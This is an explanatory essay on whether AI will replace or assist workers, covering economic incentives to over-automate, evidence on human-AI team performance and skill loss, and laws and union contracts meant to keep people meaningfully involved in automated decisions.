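Even employers' demand alone doesn't necessarily favor the most productive technology. Acemoglu and colleagues describe several market failures that could lead companies to automate too much. In one, some employees have bargaining power because the company depends on their knowledge, so they earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers can increase profits by making these employees easier to replace, even if the company then produces less.

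Suppose a worker produces $100 of value and earns $60, but could earn only $40 in another job. The employer keeps $40. An automated system produces only $90 of value but costs $45, which leaves the employer $45, so the employer automates. The worker loses $20 and the employer gains $5, so together they are $15 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it.

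Taxes can have a similar effect. In the United States, companies pay much higher taxes on hiring people than on investing in algorithms to automate the work. Suppose, using invented rates, that taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of software. A worker who costs $50,000 before tax would cost $62,500 after tax, and software that costs $59,000 before tax would cost $61,950. The company would choose the software even though it costs $9,000 more before tax.

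Developers have their own reasons to keep building automation. Leading AI companies already know how to build it and sell it to businesses, and startups often hope to sell their products to these companies or be bought by them. A tool that makes workers more capable may need years of investment, while an automation product is ready now. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that can outdo people at everything. Developers who expect such machines within a few years have little reason to build tools for workers they think will soon be unnecessary.

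These are reasons to doubt that current purchases show what the market would always demand. However, Acemoglu and colleagues say their assessment that companies are neglecting pro-worker AI is informal, and they allow that such tools may sometimes be infeasible or less profitable for ordinary reasons. Developers can change their own business plans and goals, but not the tax code or the bargaining power of their customers' employees. And if AI alone became better and much cheaper than a worker, companies would automate even if taxes favored neither.

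### Can anyone change the direction?

Drago's *Technocalvinism* is a reply to Mechanize. The title compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate, since Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users.

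Drago's main example is renewable energy, which for a long time couldn't compete with fossil fuels. People who worried about the climate invested in it anyway, governments subsidized it, and costs fell as manufacturers produced more. It can now compete on price. Drago hopes AI that assists people will follow the same learning curve. Other examples are the Apollo program and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who didn't expect a return.

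In each case, as Drago acknowledges, much of the money came from people who weren't buying the product. The examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody can steer technology, but they show what governments and donors can do. A developer that depends on revenue from its customers is in a weaker position.

AI may also be harder to steer than energy. Solar panels became cheaper than coal while coal changed relatively little, but assistants and replacements often use the same models, so they improve together. Drago expects assistants to improve faster because they have more individual customers, who give developers quicker feedback. That feedback might well make assistants easier to use, but an employer that buys one still has to pay the person who uses it, so the assistant has to add enough value to cover that person's wage as well as its own price.

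Drago also hopes that researchers will have influence over what companies build because their skills are scarce. Few people can advance AI at the highest level, and one of them reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This influence was probably greater in 2025 than it is now, since agents already do much of the work in OpenAI's research department. If agents take over more of the research itself, companies will depend less on particular researchers.

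The most promising part of Drago's reply is the market for tools that help people stay employable. Many workers are threatened by automation and have a strong reason to buy such tools. But they have to pay out of their wages, and their employers often decide which software they may use at work. The tools also have to make a person with AI more useful than AI alone, or nobody will hire the person.

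Drago warns that this market depends on ordinary people still having money to spend, so developers should build the tools before automation reduces wages. Barnett's own forecast makes this more urgent. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. If that happened, the people who most needed the tools to compete could no longer afford them.

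### Coordination and delay

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People may become better at acting together, perhaps with AI's help, and could then choose which technologies to pursue. Kulveit sees a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who make human labor worthless. Coordination can improve, but institutions have often taken generations to develop, and AI could automate much of the economy sooner.

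There were some signs of coordination in 2026. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, staff at leading AI companies signed a petition calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Dean Ball were among the signatories, and Anthropic endorsed the petition. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. This is nearly the opposite of Mechanize's view. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

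But developers would find it easier to agree to slow down for safety than to agree not to replace workers. An AI catastrophe would hurt every developer, whereas customers will pay them for AI that replaces workers. An agreement among today's leading developers also wouldn't bind businesses that build their own agents with models anyone can download.

Delay could be valuable even if Mechanize is right about where we will end up. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible, though they think people can't give it up altogether. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, concedes that people can't prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down so that the world is ready, and it proposes a delay until 2040.

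Delaying automation could help workers even if it eventually eliminates every job in their profession. Suppose careers in the profession last 40 years and its members are spread evenly across ages, so about 2.5% retire each year. If people stop entering it now, a ten-year delay would let a quarter of its members retire instead of being dismissed. Students would have time to choose other careers, and voters could decide how to tax and share the profits from AI before most people lost their bargaining power.

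Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because it would postpone medical cures, which is a serious objection to slowing all AI progress. But delaying the automation of insurance claims would delay cures much less than pausing medical research would. It could still delay them somewhat, because developers use revenue from office products to pay for more capable models, which may then help researchers find cures.

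A single developer can't delay the replacement of workers for long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead held back a product that replaced workers, its customers could buy a similar one elsewhere about three months later. In that time, about 0.6% of the profession in the example would retire. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

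## Can AI designed to work with people compete with AI that works alone?

If a person with AI did better work than AI alone, customers would have a reason to keep paying the person, and developers wouldn't have to hold products back. Unger and Narayanan think this is possible in many kinds of work. They also think AI research has neglected the technical problems involved, and much of their essay is an agenda for solving them.

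### What developers would build differently

Their main proposal is the white-box agent, which shows how it reached its result. Adding a log of the agent's steps to an existing product wouldn't be enough, because those steps may make little sense to a person. Developers would have to collect the missing records of how professionals work, and treat clear intermediate work as part of doing the task well.

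A white-box agent handling a claim for water damage might show that it refused the claim because it assumed the pipe burst on Tuesday, a day before the policy began. A handler who had spoken to the customer could correct the date and let the agent redo whatever depended on it. If the agent showed only the refusal, the handler could only accept it or start from scratch.

Programmers can already work roughly this way because coding agents write source code that people can read and edit. By Unger and Narayanan's reasoning, many lawyers, doctors and scientists are closer to the engineers in the thought experiment, who receive only finished programs that they can hardly read. Unger and Narayanan want to create an equivalent of public code repositories in every field that lacks one.

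But software also shows the limits of this idea, because readable work lets people take part without making them necessary. Few fields have better records of how people work, yet Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

The agenda also calls for faster agents. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow agent to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. A dozen questions would mean four hours of waiting, so it makes sense to write one long instruction and come back when everything is finished. If each answer takes five seconds, you wait one minute in total and can change your mind as you go. Slow agents therefore encourage people to delegate, even if nobody intended that. But a fast model may have less time to reason, and a customer who cares only about the finished work could prefer the slow one.

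Researchers identified some of these problems long before language models. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) argued that team members must be able to predict one another's actions, and that machines would have to negotiate goals and help manage people's attention. Today's agents can at least discuss goals in plain English. Their behavior is still hard to predict, partly because developers keep replacing their models and users must relearn where each new one fails.

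### Do people and AI do better together?

A collaborative product can compete on quality only if people and AI together outperform whichever is better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever performed better alone, people or AI.

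When people alone did better than AI alone, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When AI alone did better, people working with AI did worse than AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The first two tasks in this table come from a single study in that analysis, and the other two come from the medical studies discussed earlier.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
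|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering dermatology questions with CORA | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Diagnosing written cases (2024 trial) | 74% | 90% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. When a person makes the final decision, the combined accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the mistakes the person corrects, minus the right answers the person changes to wrong ones. In the dermatology study, physicians changed 36 more of CORA's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which accounts for the whole gap in accuracy between CORA and the physicians who used it.

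As AI improves, a person who checks its answers has to spoil fewer of the right ones to be useful. Suppose the person corrects half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they fix five answers in every 100, so they improve overall accuracy only if they spoil fewer than one in 18 of the right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they have to spoil fewer than one in 198.

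However, most of these experiments tested only one way of working together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the experiments produced only four results, so the difference could easily be chance. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, also showed a small gain on average, but there were too few results to be sure. Because the analysis needed separate scores for people and AI, it left out any task that either couldn't do alone, and collaboration might be most valuable on those tasks.

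### What changes with newer AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments also tested AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 when eight unusual experiments were excluded.

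We can't conclude that collaboration has become worse, because the margins of error overlap and the experiments differ. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now old. But adding AI no longer gave people a large advantage where they alone outperformed AI alone, which is discouraging because the earlier analysis had found its gains there.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports the idea that the usual arrangement works poorly. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas in 2024 explanations had made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a possible reason for the earlier result. It reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with gains when participants found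 out whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, but an employer could act on them cheaply, for instance by telling claims handlers which of their decisions were later overturned on appeal.

People and AI sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people without its advice, whichever did better. All three had a standard ordering formula as a starting point. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together appraised research evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either did alone.

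Diverse groups can also do well because their members make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone. Combining separate diagnoses means no doctor has to judge when to overrule the AI. But the best results required several doctors, which few hospitals could afford for routine cases.

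A company could try to get the same variety by using several AI models, but this seems to work only partly. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that used one AI model scored about 65 on a creative search task, groups that used two models scored 73, and groups that mixed people with AI scored 88. Teams of AI agents, like teams that include people, can do worse than their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), they did 6–41% worse on standard tests, partly because they compromised instead of deferring to the agent that knew most.

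Better coordination might help both kinds of team. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that adding team members could make results worse, while a shared memory and clear rules about who approves what improved them. But the study used AI to simulate the people, and simulated people may behave differently from real colleagues.

### The same AI as a chatbot or a tutor

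People need enough knowledge to notice an AI's mistakes, and a product's design can affect whether they gain it. The clearest test is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, others with a GPT-4 tutor, and a control group with only textbooks and notes. The tutor gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

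During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the control group. The tutor's design therefore prevented most of the harm, which is strong evidence that developers can influence which skills people keep. However, the tutor group's gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam, and we can't tell how much of the tutor's success came from the hints and how much from the teachers.

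Newer models can have the same effect as the chatbot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let people use GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 participants, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The session took about 15 minutes. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so people might try harder at work.

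Most participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two groups of AI users had done similarly well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through an Anthropic research program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to paid work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library and gave half of them an assistant that used GPT-4o. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes code.

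Everyone with AI in this experiment had the same product, so the experiment doesn't compare two designs, but people used the product differently. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so we can't be sure that asking questions helped. If it did, they learned much more by spending less than three extra minutes. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which require less thought from the user. Agents could also save far more time, so employers would give up more time by insisting that staff understand the work.

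Better models won't necessarily help people learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined many studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5.

A developer that sells an AI tutor needs customers who want to learn. A school can give students the tutor and forbid chatbots that simply answer their questions, but an adult who wants an answer can open another product. Employers have a reason to pay for learning if their staff stay long enough to use what they learned. If most people leave after two years, an employer may prefer the product that finishes the immediate work fastest.

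### How long will people have something to add?

The strongest argument for AI working alone is that people add value mainly by correcting its mistakes, and these are becoming rarer. The same trend ended most of the human role in advanced chess. A team of a person and an AI also has to outperform AI alone by enough to cover the person's pay. Suppose the 10% gain in the inventory experiment meant 10% more profit. A company that earns $2 million a year from its inventory would gain $200,000, which would pay for a planner, but a shop that earns $100,000 would gain only $10,000.

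In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue for collaboration. They say imperfect automation isn't a first step toward full automation, because a system that almost works can still be useless. They expected AI to remain too limited for widespread full automation for another decade. This already looks doubtful for some work, since OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But somebody has to understand the rest well enough to take over. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) expects jobs to change radically but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

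People may keep an advantage for a long time in work where the goal is unclear. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. By a strict measure, 15% of sessions succeeded when the user seemed to be a novice in the subject, compared with 28–33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. Professional programmers did only slightly better than people in other occupations, so knowing what the software should do seems to matter more than knowing how to write it.

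Claude judged both the users' knowledge and the outcome from the same transcripts, so a session that went well could have made its user look more knowledgeable. Even if more knowledgeable users do get better results, the person with the goal doesn't have to be an employee. Someone who wants a house extension has to decide what they want from it, but they could work that out with an AI agent instead of an architect.

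Local knowledge also gives people an advantage. A nurse may notice that a patient has stopped eating, and a mechanic may remember that a particular aircraft's door always sticks. This advantage disappears once the information is in a database. White-box agents could speed up this loss, because each time a claims handler corrects an assumption, the developer gets a record it could use to train a replacement.

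Some customers want a person even if AI does the work equally well, as Klarna may have discovered. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish schools. Most of them used it to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and the students enjoyed the courses less. The effect is small, and worse teaching materials could explain it. But the teachers were still in the classroom, so delegating even the preparation may take away something that students value. Better AI won't remove a customer's preference for a person, though a much lower price might persuade many of these customers to accept AI anyway.

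Accountability could outlast the other advantages, because the person doesn't have to be better than AI at anything. Fortune (2026) quotes Hala Jalwan, whose start-up sells AI agents that take over purchasing work from outsourced teams, as saying that someone still has to set the objective and "remain accountable for the outcome". Jalwan has a commercial reason to reassure people, but the point is sound, since a company can't discipline an AI agent or hold it liable for a mistake. But a few people can be accountable for a lot of work. If one manager answers for agents that do the work of 50 buyers, the other 49 have lost their say in what the company buys, and the manager may know too little about any purchase to question it. A company also gains little from having an accountable person unless customers, courts or regulators can hold that person to account.

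## Can the law keep humans involved in decisions?

Laws and contracts can make companies keep people involved in decisions. They protect different things, but a company can comply with either and still give those people little influence.

| What the rule protects | Example | Who has to act | How a company might keep a person with little influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's right to avoid a fully automated decision | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | The organization that makes the decision | Someone quickly approves whatever the software recommends |
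| The ability to supervise an AI system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | The developer and the organization that uses the system | The product has an override that nobody uses |
| Decisions that only a qualified person may make | California's rule on refusing medical care | The insurer | A doctor signs without thinking about the case |
| Jobs | The contract of US East Coast dockworkers | The employer | One operator supervises many machines |

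### A right to avoid fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. Organizations can still fully automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or another law authorizes it. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

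Article 22 therefore probably doesn't stop Allianz from settling pet insurance claims automatically. The sums are small, the customer has a contract, and Allianz already promises that a person will take over if the customer complains.

The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, because a company might only need someone to click a button. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have lost their protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the bank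 didn't know how the score was calculated.

Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków reviewed these cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as fully automated. By this reasoning, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp automated decisions.

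The United Kingdom has written a similar test into law but weakened the rule it applies to. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. But the Act lets organizations fully automate significant decisions in many more cases, provided they tell people and let them contest the result. The main remaining restrictions concern sensitive data, such as health records. British companies therefore have less reason to claim that a person was involved when none was.

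In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening the EU's rule. Under its proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the approach of prohibiting automated decisions with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments dropped the change in an early compromise draft.

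The governments agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### A duty to make oversight possible

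The EU's AI Act puts part of the burden on developers. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps the police. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
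- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Oversight has to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so a developer that builds a more autonomous product should have to do more to ensure that people can supervise it. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

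Dividing responsibility between the developer and the employer is fairly sensible, because the developer decides how hard it is to reverse a recommendation and the employer decides how many recommendations someone has to review in an hour. But it also lets each blame the other when a reviewer misses a mistake.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match could do someone particular harm.

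Developers and their customers don't have to follow any of this yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for systems such as applicant screening and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

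The amendment also weakened a more general duty to train people. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but many systems aren't high-risk. Allianz's pet insurance software probably isn't, because the Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not pet insurance claims.

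### How an employer could comply in form only

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applications, and a retailer uses it to fill 200 vacancies a year. Each vacancy attracts 1,000 applicants, and the software recommends rejecting 900 of them. This table compares changes that would give recruiters real influence with cheaper changes that might look similar in a compliance file.

| Requirement | A change that gives recruiters influence | A change mostly in form |
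|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The developer reports which applicants the software tends to misjudge | The developer supplies a long manual that few recruiters read |
| Be aware of automation bias | The retailer plants some wrong rejections and tells recruiters which they missed | A warning appears at the top of the screen |
| Interpret the output | The software shows which parts of an application lowered its rank | The software shows a score out of 100 |
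| Override the output | Restoring an applicant takes one click | Restoring an applicant requires a written justification |
| Stop the system | Any recruiter can pause the screening | Only the IT department can pause it |
| Have competent, well-supported overseers | Recruiters get enough time, and nobody penalizes them for disagreeing | A trained recruiter has an hour to approve 900 rejections |

The retailer has a financial reason to choose the last column. Reading all 900 rejected applications at four minutes each takes 60 hours, which comes to €2,400 per vacancy if a recruiter costs €40 an hour. At five seconds each, it takes 75 minutes and costs €50. That saves the retailer €2,350 per vacancy, or €470,000 a year.

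A regulator might still decide that the cheap version breaks the law, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". The retailer could also violate the GDPR if the recruiter approves rejections too quickly to consider them, because a court could follow the Amsterdam ruling and treat the decisions as fully automated. But neither law sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so the regulator would have to argue about what happened in this company.

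The vague wording has advantages too. The retailer might ask recruiters to read only the 100 rejected applications with the software's lowest confidence scores, which would take under seven hours and cost about €267. If most of the mistaken rejections were among those 100, this might do more good than rushing through all 900. A law that required someone to read every application would rule this out, or at least make it pointless.

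The developer could avoid the new duties for some time. High-risk systems already on the market before the deadline fall under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterward. If the developer sells its software in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone, neither the developer nor the retailer has to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their designs change. Many products will probably lose this exemption because AI companies replace their models so often, but this depends largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

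### Decisions that only a person may make

Some laws reserve particular decisions for a person. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, forbids AI from denying, delaying or changing medical care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

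This is much more specific than Article 14. California already required a qualified professional to make these denials, but this law also specifies what that person has to consider. Signing denials in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described doctors doing, would seem to break it. A doctor could still open each file and give it little thought, because the law sets no minimum time for a review.

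The law restricts only decisions that could hurt the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve care automatically. This seems like a good design because patients rarely need protection from an approval, and an insurer that has to pay for a doctor's time on each denial has less reason to deny cheap treatments. But state insurance laws generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

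Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars AI from communicating therapeutically with clients or making therapeutic decisions by itself. A licensed professional must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Therapists can still use AI for work such as scheduling and, if clients consent, for keeping records. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000 each.

The Illinois law protects therapists' role in anything sold as therapy, but someone who can't afford a therapist might get something similar by describing their problems to a general chatbot. So a law that reserves a decision for professionals works better when people can't easily do without those professionals. For example, a patient who needs an insurer to pay for surgery can't get the money from a chatbot.

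Employers have faced looser rules. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on the software, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because it would have imposed notification duties even on businesses that used harmless tools.

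California's privacy regulator took a more flexible approach. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses must notify people before using it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules gave businesses that already used such technology until January 2027 to comply.

A business can avoid these duties by involving a person, but that person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses can therefore either use a reviewer who meets this standard or take on more obligations toward customers. They also have a reason to claim that a reviewer meets the standard when the reviewer does not.

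### Rules that protect the job itself

A company can keep a person in charge of a decision while cutting most of the people who used to make it. Rules that protect jobs address these cuts more directly. For example, California's legislature voted in 2023 to require a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks on public roads. Newsom vetoed this bill too, saying state regulators already had enough power to keep the trucks safe, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

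Unions have won some protections that lawmakers didn't provide. The contract that ended the 2023 Writers Guild strike barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work and from requiring writers to use AI. It also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which protects employment more directly than a rule about who makes decisions.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their new contract, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment. An earlier version defined such equipment as "devoid of human interaction". Under that definition, a crane with a remote operator would not count as fully automated, even if the operator also looked after several other cranes. The number of jobs therefore depends on separate staffing terms.

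These contracts depend on the threat of a strike, so the dockworkers' union will have much less bargaining power in 2030 if automated ports can handle most of the cargo by then. A statute has a similar weakness if employers need workers less and workers lose political influence, but it doesn't expire after six years.

In China, workers have challenged dismissals that employers blamed on AI. In one case, which Beijing authorities publicized in December 2025, a mapping company had replaced manual data collection with AI and dismissed an employee surnamed Liu. Chinese law permits dismissal after a major change in the objective circumstances on which a contract was based, if the two sides can't agree on new terms. The arbitrators held that Liu's dismissal was unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so the adoption wasn't such a change. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion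 about a worker who had refused a lower-paid job.

The Chinese rulings make it more expensive for companies to dismiss people whose work AI does, but companies can still use AI. A worker who is unlawfully dismissed can ask for the job back or take twice the normal severance, which usually comes to two months' pay for each year of service. After 15 years at a company, that is 30 months' pay. If the AI were free and did the whole job, the company would recover this cost in two and a half years.

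None of this helps people the company never hires, like the young workers missing from the US payroll data. Strong protection against dismissal could leave them worse off, because employers might avoid hiring anyone they expect to replace.

### Evidence that people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others told officials to use their discretion or required meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. People often followed bad advice from algorithms, and they also overruled good advice.

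Green argues that such policies can therefore be worse than useless, because they make it easier for a government to justify a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When that person fails, the agency and the developer can blame him or her. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to seek public approval.

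This is a strong criticism of rules that only add a reviewer. The EU's Article 14 is a partial improvement because it requires developers to make oversight practical and mentions automation bias. But it only requires that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness may not help much, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint that governance frameworks in general set out what overseers must be able to do, but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision.

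Green's criticism applies less to rules that aren't meant to catch AI's mistakes. Requiring a minimum number of writers preserves jobs even if the writers miss those mistakes, and requiring a named official gives a court someone to question. The government algorithms Green studied also predate today's language models. Better explanations could make oversight easier, but agents that take hundreds of steps make it harder.

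There is no evidence yet on how companies comply with Article 14, since the main duties don't apply until December 2027. New York City's experience is discouraging. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and notices from 13.

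We can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company can avoid scrutiny by saying that its recruiters make the decisions and concluding that it has nothing to publish. In December 2025, the state's auditors reported finding at least 17 possible problems at 32 companies where the city agency in charge had found one problem.

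Enforcement seems to work better when people know about a decision and have a lot to lose from it, as did the refused loan applicant who brought the SCHUFA case and the drivers who brought the case against Uber. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked them 640th, let alone whether a recruiter looked at their application for five seconds or four minutes.

### The incentive to evade

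If a restriction costs companies enough, *Gradual Disempowerment* warns, they may hand authority to AI systems "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". The retailer in the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose regulators would fine it €5 million for sham oversight. If it cares only about money, it will comply when:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > savings from evasion

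The retailer saves €470,000 a year by rushing its reviews, so a 9.4% chance of a fine each year is enough to deter it. If better AI let the retailer automate ten times as much work, rushing the reviews would save it €4.7 million a year, and regulators would need a 94% chance of catching it. They could raise the fine instead, since the AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, whichever is higher for large companies. But the incentive to rush reviews grows as AI takes over more valuable work, so regulators would have to keep raising either the fine or the chance of imposing it.

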